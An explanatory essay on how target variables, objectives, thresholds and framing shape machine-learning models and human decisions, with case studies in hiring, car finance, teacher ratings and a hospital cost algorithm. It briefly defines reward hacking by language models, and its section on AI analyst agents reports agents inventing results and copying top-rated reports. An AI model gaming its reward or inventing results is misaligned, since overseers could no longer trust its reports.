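# How problem formulation, choice of objective and presentation shape AI behaviour and human judgement

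## From a goal to a trained model: the choices involved

Problem formulation means turning a goal into a task that people can train a model to perform. It includes deciding what the model should predict, for whom, and how its predictions will become decisions. A model here is a rule that a computer fits to past examples and then applies to new cases. Banks use models to screen loan applicants, courts use them to inform bail decisions, and chatbot companies train their systems by related methods. Training requires a quantity that a computer can calculate, and since goals seldom come in that form, someone has to translate them.

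Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe an employer who wants to hire "good" sales staff. The employer may have personable people in mind, but that quality is hard to specify and harder to measure, while sales figures are easy to monitor. The employer therefore defines a good employee as the one with the highest predicted sales. This replaces the question of whom to hire with the question of how much each applicant will sell, and the two can have different answers.

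### Goal, construct and target variable

Senior managers set the goal, usually in general terms, such as a sales department that does well over many years. To use it in hiring, they or their personnel staff have to name a quality that serves it, in this case employee quality. Employee quality is a construct, something people care about but cannot observe directly. Reasonable people disagree about what a construct means, and no dataset will settle the disagreement. For example, one sales director might define a good employee as someone who closes deals, and another as someone customers trust and colleagues want to work with.

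Managers and data analysts then pick a target variable, the recorded quantity that the model will predict. In the example it is first-year sales or, in a simpler version, whether a person reaches a yearly sales quota. Either one is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the construct. The textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022) singles out this step because bias in the target variable is certain to carry over into the predictions, while bias in the model's other data may not. According to another chapter of the book, *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, poor choices usually arise because decision makers settle on a "target of convenience", one for which they already have data. The same chapter explains why the choice matters so much. A traditional hiring committee argues about how much experience or references should count, but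 once it has a target variable, the training procedure sets those weights, and the target is most of what remains to argue about. The best-known example of a poorly chosen target comes from a healthcare algorithm that predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their medical needs.

Sales figures can be quite misleading when used to choose managers. *Promotions and the Peter Principle* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2019) analysed almost 40,000 sales workers in 131 firms. A worker who sold twice as much as a colleague was about 15% more likely to be promoted in a given month. Among workers who became managers, however, a doubling of earlier sales was associated with 7.5% lower value added, measured by the improvement in subordinates' sales. Workers with more experience of sharing sales with colleagues made better managers, but firms did not favour them for promotion. The study does not show that past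 sales fail to predict future sales, but it matters to an employer who hires salespeople partly as future managers. The firms were not necessarily making a mistake, because the paper also presents evidence that promoting top sellers helps to motivate other workers, so a proxy that seems poorly chosen may serve a second, unstated goal.

People can easily lose sight of the difference between construct and target variable. Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, report an exercise with 37 graduate students who had each taken at least one machine learning class. After a 45-minute lecture on how design choices can lead to harm, the students formed teams and described a prediction task. In the team working on organ transplants, some members wrote that the model would decide who should receive an organ, which is the construct, while others wrote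 that it would predict who would receive one at a given hospital, which is a target variable found in hospital records. One class is little evidence of how often professionals make the same mistake, but it shows that the confusion can occur even right after a lecture on design choices.

### Labels, objective and score

A label is the value of the target variable for one training example, so each past employee's sales record supplies one. Analysts decide which employees to include, over what period, and what to do about those who left after three months. Even exact sales figures can be misleading because, as Barocas and colleagues point out, customers may buy less from some salespeople out of prejudice, and some employees may face a hostile workplace. If the employer switches to performance reviews, the managers' own prejudices affect the labels. Random errors tend to cancel out over many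 examples, but label bias, a systematic difference between the label and the construct, does not. It is also hard to detect, because engineers usually test a model on records from the same source as the training records. Passi and Barocas warn that such a test measures how well the model predicts the label and can give a misleading picture of how well it predicts the true outcome.

With labels in hand, engineers choose an objective, the quantity that training will minimise or maximise. A common one is the sum of squared errors:

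Σ (r(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

Here xᵢ is what the employer knew about employee i when that person applied, yᵢ is the label, and r(xᵢ) is the model's prediction, or score. With unlimited data, the score that minimises this sum is the mean outcome among people with the same recorded characteristics. If the engineers use absolute differences instead of squares, it is the median. In a department where a few people win very large contracts, the mean and the median are far apart. Two models fitted to the same records could then rank the same applicants differently, and the employer may never hear that anyone chose between squares and absolute differences.

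### Threshold and errors

A score puts applicants in order. To hire anyone, the employer also needs a threshold, the score above which an applicant gets the job. Suppose that the label is simply yes or no (reached the quota or did not), so that the score p is a probability. Let F be the cost of hiring someone who misses the quota and M the cost of turning away someone who would have reached it. Hiring then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and rejecting has an expected cost of p × M. Hiring is cheaper whenever

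p > F / (F + M).

If both errors cost the same, the threshold is one half. *Classification*, the textbook's chapter on the mathematics, works through this case. If a bad hire costs three times as much as a missed seller, the threshold rises to three quarters. Managers are the natural people to set these costs, and the harm to a wrongly rejected applicant counts only if they include it. Many employers will skip the calculation. In the toy hiring model of Barocas and colleagues, the cutoff depends on how many candidates the committee wants to hire.

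The table below uses invented figures for 100 applicants in two groups of 50. The model gives each applicant a score of either 0.8 (high) or 0.2 (low), and the employer hires everyone with a high score.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High score, would reach the quota | 20 | 8 |
| High score, would miss it | 5 | 2 |
| Low score, would reach the quota | 5 | 8 |
| Low score, would miss it | 20 | 32 |
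| **Base rate** | 25 of 50 (50%) | 16 of 50 (32%) |
| **Selection rate** | 25 of 50 (50%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| **False positive rate** | 5 of 25 (20%) | 2 of 34 (6%) |
| **False negative rate** | 5 of 25 (20%) | 8 of 16 (50%) |
| **Share of high scorers who would reach the quota** | 20 of 25 (80%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| **Share of low scorers who would reach the quota** | 5 of 25 (20%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |

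The base rate is the share of a group for whom the outcome is true, here the share who would reach the quota. The selection rate is the share whom the employer hires. A false positive is a hire who misses the quota, and the false positive rate is the number of such hires divided by the number of people in the group who would miss it. A false negative is a rejected applicant who would have reached the quota, and the false negative rate is the number of such applicants divided by the number of people in the group who would have reached it. Group B has the lower false positive rate even though eight in ten hires succeed in both groups, because the rate is a share of everyone who would miss the quota, not of hires.

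That last fact is an example of calibration, which means that people with the same score have the same average outcome, whatever their group. (*Classification* calls this equality between groups "sufficiency", and reserves "calibration" for scores that also match the observed frequency, as 0.8 and 80% do here.) The model in the table is calibrated, but it still rejects half of group B's capable sellers, compared with a fifth of group A's. When base rates differ, a calibrated model will generally have unequal error rates, which causes a well-known conflict between fairness criteria.

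Changing the cutoff can have no effect or a large one. With these two scores, any cutoff between 0.2 and 0.8 produces the same 35 hires, but an employer who thinks a bad hire is more than four times as costly as a missed seller would set it above 0.8 and hire nobody.

A real employer could not fill in the whole table. Rejected applicants never sell anything for the firm, so the rows for low scorers stay blank unless it hires some of them anyway. Evaluation is easier in medicine, because a hospital can find out later which patients were ill. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites outside tests of the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning system that many hospitals use. It missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients.

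### From score to decision

So far the employer has hired strictly by score, but in many institutions a person looks at the score and then decides. When New Jersey almost eliminated cash bail in 2017, it required judges to consider an algorithmic risk assessment but left the final decision to them. People can also disregard the model, as in a large pilot study that Liu and colleagues describe. The study gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool that suggested the best programme for each jobseeker. The caseworkers largely ignored its suggestions, and even good suggestions could do little for jobseekers if caseworkers did not act on them. This is why Liu and colleagues want institutions to evaluate a predictive model as they would a policy change, by its effect on decisions and outcomes.

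Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome. A sales manager who has seen a recruit's high score may give that recruit the best territory, which helps the forecast come true. The standard mathematical treatment assumes that this doesn't happen. *Classification* states this assumption and acknowledges how often it fails.

### Language models trained on feedback

Chatbots go through a similar chain. A language model is a program that generates text piece by piece, and its developer's goal is, roughly, a useful assistant. The construct is the quality of an answer, for which nobody has a formula, so developers collect judgements. Annotators, the people who supply labels or ratings, read two answers to the same request and mark the better one. Engineers then fit a second model, the reward model, to these comparisons, so that it gives higher scores to the kind of answer that annotators preferred.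 In the common version, the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two answers with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred, while a lead of 2 gives the higher-scoring answer about an 88% chance. In the last stage, the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards answers with higher scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The developer's instructions to annotators serve the same purpose as the employer's definition of "good". But this process involves one more substitution than hiring does, because the reward stands in for the annotators' preferences, and those preferences stand in for quality. A language model can exploit a gap at either point. Scoring highly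 in a way that the designers of the reward did not intend is called reward hacking.

### Presentation and framing

Somebody, often a product designer, also decides what the recruiter sees on the screen. It could be the number 0.8, a rank, the word "recommended", or a sentence such as "eight in ten applicants like this one reach the quota". The same fact could also be written as "two in ten applicants like this one miss the quota". When describing the same facts differently changes people's judgement, psychologists call this a framing effect.

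The classic demonstration is Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes against it. One group of 152 read that under programme A "200 people will be saved", while programme B offered a one-third probability of saving all 600 and a two-thirds probability of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose A. Another group of 155 read that under programme C "400 people will die", while programme D offered a one-third probability that nobody would die and a two-thirds probability that all 600 would. In this group, 22% chose C. Programmes A and C have the same outcome, as do B and D, but support for the certain option fell by 50 percentage points when the outcomes were described as deaths instead of lives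 saved.

Tversky and Kahneman explain the shift by how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. Saving 600 lives does not feel three times as good as saving 200, so people prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving 600. Likewise, 600 deaths do not feel one and a half times as bad as 400, so people prefer the gamble when the outcomes are described as deaths.

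The wordings are arguably not quite equivalent. Programme A's description leaves readers to infer the fate of the other 400 people, and a student who read it as "at least 200" would have had a good reason to prefer it. Another experiment in the same article avoids this problem by stating every amount. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices together, one between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of $1,000, and the other between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. The sure gain and the risky loss were chosen together by 73% of people. Combined, they give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the opposite pair, which gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, and so is $10 better whether the person wins or loses. When 86 other people saw the combined options, all of them chose the better one.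 A modified version with real money produced a similar pattern.

The size of the effect may not be the same for recruiters reading scores as for students filling in questionnaires. Framing can also affect the model itself, as well as decisions about it, because annotators respond to a particular wording of a question and their answers become labels. Every choice made in developing a model therefore raises the questions of how much it changes what the model does and how much it changes what people conclude from the output.

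## How teams decide what a model should predict

Outsiders seldom see a team choose a target variable, but Passi and Barocas could because one of them worked as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce and media company from June to November 2017. The company's central data science team had eight to eleven members, including the researcher, who conducted more than 50 interviews with data scientists, managers and business analysts and took over 400 pages of notes. All names in the study are pseudonyms.

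### A car-finance project

One of the company's subsidiaries, CarCorp, gathers the details of people who want to finance a car but have poor credit or little credit history. It sells these details, known as leads, to car dealers. CarCorp's project manager wanted to use machine learning to improve the quality of the leads, so that dealers would keep buying them.

The staff first had to agree on what made a lead good. Some thought it depended on the person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the car the person wanted. Everyone accepted that a good lead brings a dealer business, so they settled on financeability, meaning whether the dealer could finance the purchase. Dealers had different approval processes, so someone turned down by one dealer might get a loan through another. The task was therefore to match each lead with the dealer most likely to finance the purchase.

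The data scientists needed records of dealers' past decisions to do this. Few dealers shared them, since they had little to gain, and the data scientists concluded that matching was impossible with so few records. They told the business staff to invest in collecting more. Meanwhile, both groups looked for a substitute in CarCorp's existing data.

Credit scores seemed promising because they matter a lot to dealers. But federal law prevented CarCorp from getting exact scores from credit bureaus without each person's consent, and people had no reason to give consent to a company that did not lend money. CarCorp had scores for only about 10% of its leads, and only as ranges. The business staff hoped a model could learn from these leads to predict everyone else's scores. However, different suppliers divided the scale differently (one might use 476–525 and another 451–500), so the ranges overlapped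 and could not be used directly as labels.

The business analysts then suggested simplifying the task to predicting whether a person's score was above or below 500, because market research and word of mouth in the trade indicated that a score above 500 greatly improved the chances of a loan. However, many records fell between 476 and 525, and models did little better than a coin flip at separating these people into the two classes. Free tax statistics by postcode did not help. The team considered buying data from Experian, a credit bureau, but the data scientist could not tell whether it would be useful without having it, and buying data that might be useless made no sense. Two months later the company stopped the project.

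Each substitution had a sensible reason, but by the end a person with a credit score of 510 would have counted as a good lead even if the dealer had no suitable car for them. Some staff had originally considered having a suitable car part of a lead's quality. Passi and Barocas argue that the goal itself also changed. Their best evidence is one business analyst's explanation of the failure. He said that people have bad credit for thousands of reasons, so it was too hard to tell one kind of low score from another. This explains why the team could not sort people around the 500 line, but it doesn't address whether dealers would keep buying leads, which was why the project began.

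Passi and Barocas describe the goal as recognisably similar throughout but different in practice. This partly supports the objection that the goal of keeping dealers never changed and the staff simply ran out of ways to measure progress towards it. For borrowers, the practical difference was large. Most applicants would have had some chance of reaching a dealer under the matching plan, but people below the line might have reached none under the 500 rule, even if dealers had financed people like them before. But matching would also have repeated any prejudice in dealers' past decisions, while the 500 rule might have led dealers to consider people they usually ignored. Which plan is fairer depends on whether access to loans or dealers' bias matters more. The staff did not explicitly debate this, and the available data, costs and business needs settled the matter.

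Passi and Barocas describe a single project, which they chose because the work of formulating the problem was especially visible. They saw similar dynamics in several other projects at the company but do not say how many.

### Whether the question or the method is at fault

When a model has an objectionable target, people disagree about where the fault lies. Passi and Barocas discuss this using financial-aid leveraging, in which universities predict how much each applicant is willing to pay and offer just enough aid to attract the students they want. In an example they take from the writer Matthew Quirk, a university has $20,000, enough to cover a poor student's full tuition. It instead splits the money into four $5,000 discounts for wealthier students who would otherwise go elsewhere. The four each pay the remaining $15,000 a year, bringing in $240,000 over four years, while equally qualified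 poorer applicants lose out.

Jack Cook, who has written on the ethics of data mining, blames the question the university asked in a similar case. He argues that the results would have been different if the university had looked for the most diverse group of students that would achieve a certain graduation rate. Peter Danielson puts more of the blame on the methods, because once universities can predict how each applicant will respond to a discount, they can devise admissions strategies they might not otherwise have considered.

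Both could be right, since a method can make a bad question more likely and somebody still decides to ask it. Passi and Barocas find this answer unhelpful because it leaves out the work in between, when staff decide what makes a good student, how to weigh diversity against cost, and what to do with the predictions. The CarCorp case partly supports them. Nobody there set out to exclude people with scores below 500, and no algorithm required it. The threshold came from a credit-reporting law, missing records and a piece of trade wisdom. But Cook could still object, because CarCorp's managers wanted to satisfy dealers from the start, and borrowers' interests counted only where they matched the dealers'. A more careful choice of proxy would not have changed that, so a reviewer of such a project would need to examine the original aim as well as the later substitutions.

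### How data scientists revise a target

Data scientists in other fields describe similar changes of target. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen of them, eight in education and seven in healthcare. Each described a past project and then worked through a hypothetical one, such as predicting which students were "academically at-risk". They discussed which outcomes would make good targets, before and after seeing how well models predicted each one. "Bricolage" is the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's term for making things from whatever is at hand.

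The interviewees judged a target by five criteria. Validity is how well it captures the construct, and predictability is how accurately a model can predict it. They also wanted simplicity, portability (whether other schools or hospitals could use the same definition) and modest demands on resources. When these conflicted, they were often more willing to compromise on validity than on predictability. One interviewee used a firm AU-ROC cutoff of 0.7 to decide whether to continue with a project. AU-ROC, a common measure of accuracy, is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random person with the outcome than to a random person without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Validity has no comparable single measure, which may be why people were more willing to compromise on it.

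If a target failed on one of the criteria, the interviewees had five strategies for changing it. One was piggybacking, which meant borrowing a formulation from an earlier project. This saves time but can carry over a flaw. One team building software to grade essays from one to six adopted the most prominent accuracy measure in the literature. The resulting model almost never gave a six, although some students would submit 30 to 60 attempts to get a perfect score. The team eventually changed the measure.

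Composing means combining several outcomes into one target. An interviewee who wanted to predict the "academic work ethic" of first-year university students fitted a model that predicted school grades from standardised test scores, and then took the difference:

work ethic = actual grades − grades predicted from test scores

Students whose grades were lower than predicted counted as having a poor work ethic. In a class the interviewee taught, these students were more willing than others to copy homework, and the predictions also closely matched who stayed on and graduated. This gives the measure some support, but illness, a part-time job or a harsh grader would also lower a student's grades relative to test scores, and illness or a job could affect graduation too.

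In swapping, data scientists replace one outcome with another, as CarCorp's team did. An interviewee working on complications of diabetes started with heart disease, found it hard to predict, and switched to kidney function. Kidney function was easier to predict, but the model's inputs included kidney measurements closely related to how the outcome was defined, so its accuracy may have meant little. The interviewee tolerated this because the project was meant to demonstrate a method. They would have worried more if doctors were going to use the model.

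Bridging replaces a measure that is hard to obtain with one that is easier to obtain, and checks the substitute against the original. A data scientist at an online maths-tutoring platform wanted to know whether rewritten lessons helped weak readers, but had test scores from only a small fraction of schools. So the team estimated each student's reading ability from an early lesson and used the available test scores to check the estimates.

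The remaining strategy, refining, means making small changes to a definition. One interviewee worked with a vet to write rules for identifying animal diseases in clinical records. They revised the rules 20 to 30 times, and the interviewee was content to leave 10% of cases mislabelled as long as the rules covered the main features of each disease.

Sometimes no strategy works. One interviewee had built a model that predicted the results of tests for coeliac disease with good accuracy, but then realised that the patients with test results had already looked ill to their doctors. The clinic planned to use the model on all its patients. The team found no feasible remedy and gave up. Only later did the interviewee learn of a suitable method from biostatistics, so a project's success can depend on which methods its members know.

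Guerdan and colleagues recruited interviewees through their own professional networks, and the interviewees described their projects from memory. The study is therefore better evidence of which strategies data scientists use than of how often those strategies produce bad targets.

### Testing a target before using it

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, recommend a more formal approach. A team would first define the construct, which is what it wants to measure, then state the assumptions that connect the construct to the data, and test them before anyone uses the results. Jacobs and Wallach take their tests from the social sciences, where construct validity means the degree to which a measurement captures the intended construct.

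One of their examples is teacher effectiveness. Many American school districts estimate it with "value-added" models, which rely on changes in pupils' test scores. Leaving out some detail, one widely used model assumes that

pupil's score = average score + Σ (share of teaching time × teacher's effect) + error

The average is for the district or state, and the sum covers the pupil's current and previous teachers in the subject. A teacher's rating comes from the estimated effects on all of his or her pupils. The equation has no term for a pupil's home life or health.

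Jacobs and Wallach begin with reliability, which means getting similar results from repeated measurements when the construct has not changed. They cite Tim Clifford, a respected New York teacher with over 26 years of experience, who scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is unlikely to have improved that much in a year.

They then distinguish seven aspects of validity. Face validity is whether the results look plausible, and Clifford's results do not. Content validity is whether the measure covers the whole construct and nothing else. Test scores reflect only part of what a good teacher does, and how pupils learn may be more complex than the sum of successive teachers' effects.

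Convergent validity is agreement with established measures of the same construct. Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher, received a low rating from a model despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents. One disagreement does not prove that the model was wrong, since the reviewers could have been too generous. Agreement can also be misleading, because two models that use the same test scores would probably give similar ratings, and both could be wrong for the same reason.

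A measure lacks discriminant validity if it partly captures something other than what it is meant to measure. Researchers found that the value-added model consistently gave lower ratings to teachers at schools with more non-white pupils, poorer pupils and English learners. Jacobs and Wallach think it far more likely that these ratings reflect social inequalities than that more effective teachers avoid those schools. They present the finding as a harmful consequence of the model, but it also suggests that the model partly measures pupils' circumstances.

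Two further tests are of whether the ratings are useful. The ratings have predictive validity if they predict related facts that the model does not use, perhaps how many pupils finish school. They have hypothesis validity if they support well-founded theories, such as the theory that teachers improve during their first few years. Jacobs and Wallach doubt that such unstable ratings could support many such theories.

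Finally, consequential validity concerns what happens when people use the measure. Many districts used the ratings in decisions about resources and teachers' jobs, which encouraged teachers to teach to the test. Teaching to the test also makes scores a worse guide to teaching. Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, so a team has to weigh the results of all these validity tests together.

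The tests probably would not have saved CarCorp's project. They would have shown that the 500 threshold ignored salaries, dealers' stock and differences between dealers, but the staff had already discussed these, and no test could have supplied the missing records. Guerdan and colleagues make the more general point that the formal approach assumes a team can collect data to suit its construct, while data scientists usually have to reuse records made for another purpose. One interviewee said, "you can't create data that don't exist". Collecting more data can also be harmful. The data scientist at the maths-tutoring platform opposed extra testing because it would take time away from lessons. Jacobs and Wallach concede that their tests can be time-consuming, but consider ignoring them riskier.

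The two approaches overlap. A team can run many of the tests on existing records, and the interviewees often did something similar without using the formal terms. For example, one objected to using length of hospital stay to measure illness because staffing and crowding also affect it, which is a concern about discriminant validity.

People disagree about what to do with a target that fails. Jacobs and Wallach would not use it where the consequences would compromise values worth upholding. Guerdan and colleagues' interviewees asked whether it was good enough for the purpose, and accepted more flaws when the stakes seemed low. This is reasonable for someone revising maths lessons, but it lets the people who want a project to succeed judge its stakes. In several projects, participants lowered their standards of validity to gain accuracy or simplicity. Guerdan and colleagues therefore suggest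 that teams set a minimum for each criterion before they begin. A team could still change its target, but it would have more trouble lowering the standard unnoticed. With such a minimum, CarCorp's staff might have stopped when they found they had too few records of dealers' decisions.

### AI agents that choose their own measures

Researchers have recently started giving similar choices to AI agents, which are language models that write and run code, examine the results and decide what to do next. In the published experiments, agents answer research questions rather than build models for lenders or hospitals, but an agent deciding how to measure "trading volume" faces much the same problem as a team defining a good lead.

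Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 AI agents ten years of trading records for a fund that tracks the American stock market. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude models, 100 on Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on Opus 4.6. Each worked alone and tested six hypotheses, including whether trading volume had changed over time. Agents that measured volume in dollars typically found growth of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares typically found a decline of 4.6% a year. Both answers can be correct because people can spend more money on fewer shares when share prices rise. The choice between dollars and shares accounted for 95% of the variation in the agents' estimates of the trend.

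The choice of measure also depended on the model. To test market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents measured whether one price movement helps to predict the next (autocorrelation), while all the Opus agents compared the variability of prices over shorter and longer periods (variance ratios). In a separate check, 34 of 35 OpenAI agents measured volume in shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. Someone who consulted only one company's agents could easily have reached a different answer about the same market than someone who consulted another's.

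Gao and Xiao then had AI reviewers comment on each agent's work. In response, 42% of the agents changed their measures, but the estimates stayed about as far apart. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports brought many estimates much closer together, apparently because the agents copied what they saw. But when measuring volume, 87% of the agents using dollars switched to shares and 68% of those using shares switched to dollars, which is hard to explain as a reasoned choice.

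Analysts can disagree even when the target is fixed in advance. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, told AI agents exactly what quantity to estimate and left the rest of the analysis to them. They ran 4,946 analyses with four language models on three datasets, one of which concerned whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Agents with the same data and instructions disagreed about whether the evidence supported the hypothesis. A separate AI auditor rejected a third of the analyses for faults such as invented results, but the rest still varied widely.

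The wording of the instructions also mattered. Bertran and colleagues told some agents that the hypothesis was implausible and encouraged others to search aggressively for analyses that supported it. The share of analyses supporting the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher in the second group, depending on the dataset. Simply describing the hypothesis as plausible instead of implausible had a modest effect. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) reports a stronger influence of prior beliefs. Across political science, public health, psychology and biology, agents with opposing beliefs often reached opposing conclusions from the same data. The two studies' results may differ because their prompts expressed those beliefs more or less forcefully. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) reports that results can vary even when the prompt stays the same, and recommends running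 an analysis many times and with models from at least two providers.

Agents can also show people how much a result depends on the choice of measure. In a second experiment, Gao and Xiao had one agent list the possible choices in the analysis behind a published paper and another rate whether each was defensible. A third then ran the analysis with different combinations of the acceptable choices. They did this for ten papers, at a median cost of $56 each. In one case, the paper's conclusion held in 58% of the analyses that used the published definition of the outcome, but in only 2% of those that used an alternative definition. The method cannot test a choice that no agent lists. In the trading experiment, all 150 agents estimated change by fitting a trend line, whereas 58% of human teams in an earlier study of similar questions had used a relative-change method. Gao and Xiao think the wording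 of their instructions may be partly responsible.

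## What happens when a model predicts a proxy

CarCorp's staff could tell that a credit score of 500 left out much of what makes a good lead. Usually the gap between proxy and construct is harder to spot, because a proxy can work well for most people and badly for some. Passi and Barocas, drawing on earlier work by Barocas and the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, describe three ways the choice of target can disadvantage a group: uneven distribution, poorer prediction and poorer measurement.

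### How a target can disadvantage a group

The target may be unevenly distributed across groups. If members of one group sell less on average, an employer who hires on predicted sales will hire fewer of them, even if all the sales figures and predictions are accurate. This can be lawful if the employer has a defensible reason for caring about sales. An employer could also choose a target because it correlates with race or sex, which would be intentional discrimination but hard to prove if the target looks neutral. Or the employer may have overlooked another target that would serve the business just as well and exclude fewer people.

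A target can also be harder to predict for one group because the training data contain few of its members or lack information that matters for them. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, trained a model to recognise conditions on chest X-rays. For pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), its AU-ROC was 0.73 for white patients and 0.68 for Black patients. Assuming the recorded diagnoses are equally reliable for both groups, the model was worse at recognising pneumothorax in Black patients. The review *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* mentions a similar problem with SCORE2, a European score for the risk of heart disease, which performs less well in the Netherlands for poorer people and people of non-Dutch origin.

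Ordinary tests can reveal both problems if someone breaks the results down by group, but they can miss a target that is measured less accurately for one group. Suppose that in each of two towns, 20 of every 100 people released from jail commit another offence. Police in the first town arrest ten of those 20, and police in the second arrest five. A model that learns from arrest records will put the risk of reoffending at 10% in the first town and 5% in the second. If engineers test it on more records from the same police forces, they will find arrest rates of 10% and 5%, so the model will look perfectly accurate. Yet it rates people released in the first town as twice as risky, although both groups are equally likely to reoffend. More arrest records would not expose the mistake, but a survey of crime victims might.

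The same thing can happen when every figure in the records is correct. For example, care might cost $2,000 a year per illness for one group of patients and $1,600 for another, perhaps because the second group has more trouble getting appointments. A hospital might offer extra help to anyone with a predicted cost of at least $8,000, using a model that predicts costs perfectly.

| Illnesses | Yearly cost, first group | Yearly cost, second group |
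|---|---|---|
| 3 | $6,000 | $4,800 |
| 4 | $8,000 | $6,400 |
| 5 | $10,000 | $8,000 |

Patients in the first group qualify with four illnesses, while those in the second need five. Better cost predictions would not help, because the model already predicts cost without error. The hospital would notice the problem only if it compared the illnesses, rather than the bills, of patients with equal scores.

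### A hospital algorithm that predicted costs

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, made this comparison for a commercial product used across the United States. PBS identified it as UnitedHealth Group's Impact Pro. Tools like it score about 200 million Americans a year, by industry estimates. Hospitals and insurers use them to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex health needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments.

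The study followed 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients of a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, all of whom had insurance. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile. For those above the 55th, it sent information to their doctors and asked the doctors to consider enrolling them.

Obermeyer and colleagues were able to examine a commercial algorithm closely, which outsiders rarely can. They had its inputs, predictions and objective, as well as the patients' later health records. The inputs were a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs. The developers had excluded race. The target variable was the patient's total medical cost in the following year.

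At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Medical tests also showed that, at the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Using earlier studies, the researchers calculated that the difference in blood sugar control alone implied a 30% difference in mortality.

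However, the scores were close to calibrated for cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. Anyone who checked the scores only against cost would have concluded that the product treated the two groups about equally.

The two results are consistent because the hospital's Black patients generated lower costs than equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year on average. The difference was still $1,144 when the researchers held the particular illnesses constant. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

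Average scores did not show this. Black patients' average score was slightly higher than white patients' (the 52nd percentile against the 50th), and so was their average yearly cost ($8,442 against $7,540). But they also had far more chronic illness, with an average of 1.9 active conditions against 1.2, and the difference in cost was smaller than the difference in illness would suggest.

Obermeyer and colleagues draw on earlier research for possible reasons. Poorer patients may struggle to reach a clinic or take time off work, even with insurance. Some Black patients distrust the health system, and some doctors treat Black patients differently. In one trial, researchers randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or white doctor, and those with a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care. Obermeyer and colleagues did not estimate how much each factor contributes.

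Expected total spending is a questionable guide to who should get care management, though there were reasons to use it. One aim of the programme was to save money, and patients with high future costs might benefit most from it. Predicting costs was also normal in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, it judged them by how well they predicted costs. But research suggests that care management does not reduce total costs. It mainly prevents medical crises, and it increases spending on primary care and help at home.

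### What changed with a different label

To see how much the target mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models in the same way on two-thirds of their data and tested them on the rest. One predicted total costs, another predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. None used race. The table describes the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile. The middle columns give these patients' share of all costs and conditions in the test data.

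| Target variable | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The proportion of Black patients in the top group nearly doubled between the first row and the last. The researchers describe the models' predictive performance as notably similar, which slightly overstates the similarity. Compared with the patients chosen by the total-cost model, those chosen by the model of chronic conditions accounted for about 40% more of the illness but about a quarter less of the cost. Switching to the chronic-conditions model would therefore have been a loss for a hospital that wanted to find its most expensive patients, but a very small one for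 a hospital that wanted to prevent emergencies, since the two models did almost equally well on avoidable costs.

Doctors had a chance to compensate for bias in the scores, because they could choose whom to enrol from a wide range of patients. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The researchers compared this share with the results of several simulated rules that enrolled the same number of people. When patients with similar scores were picked at random, at the hospital's actual enrolment rate for those scores, 18.3% of those enrolled were Black. According to the article, doctors redressed a small part of the bias, but the difference between 18.3% and 19.2% could easily be chance (p = 0.83). Enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the Black share to 29.2%.

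Doctors could have done much better even without a new score. If they had chosen the patients with the most predicted illnesses from each band of similar scores, 26.9% of those enrolled would have been Black. These patients would have accounted for 7.6% of all active chronic conditions, compared with 3.3% for the patients who actually enrolled. Doctors can't fairly be blamed for the whole gap, because enrolment also depended on a patient's clinic, continuous insurance, not living in a nursing home, and other administrative and human factors that the simulations left out.

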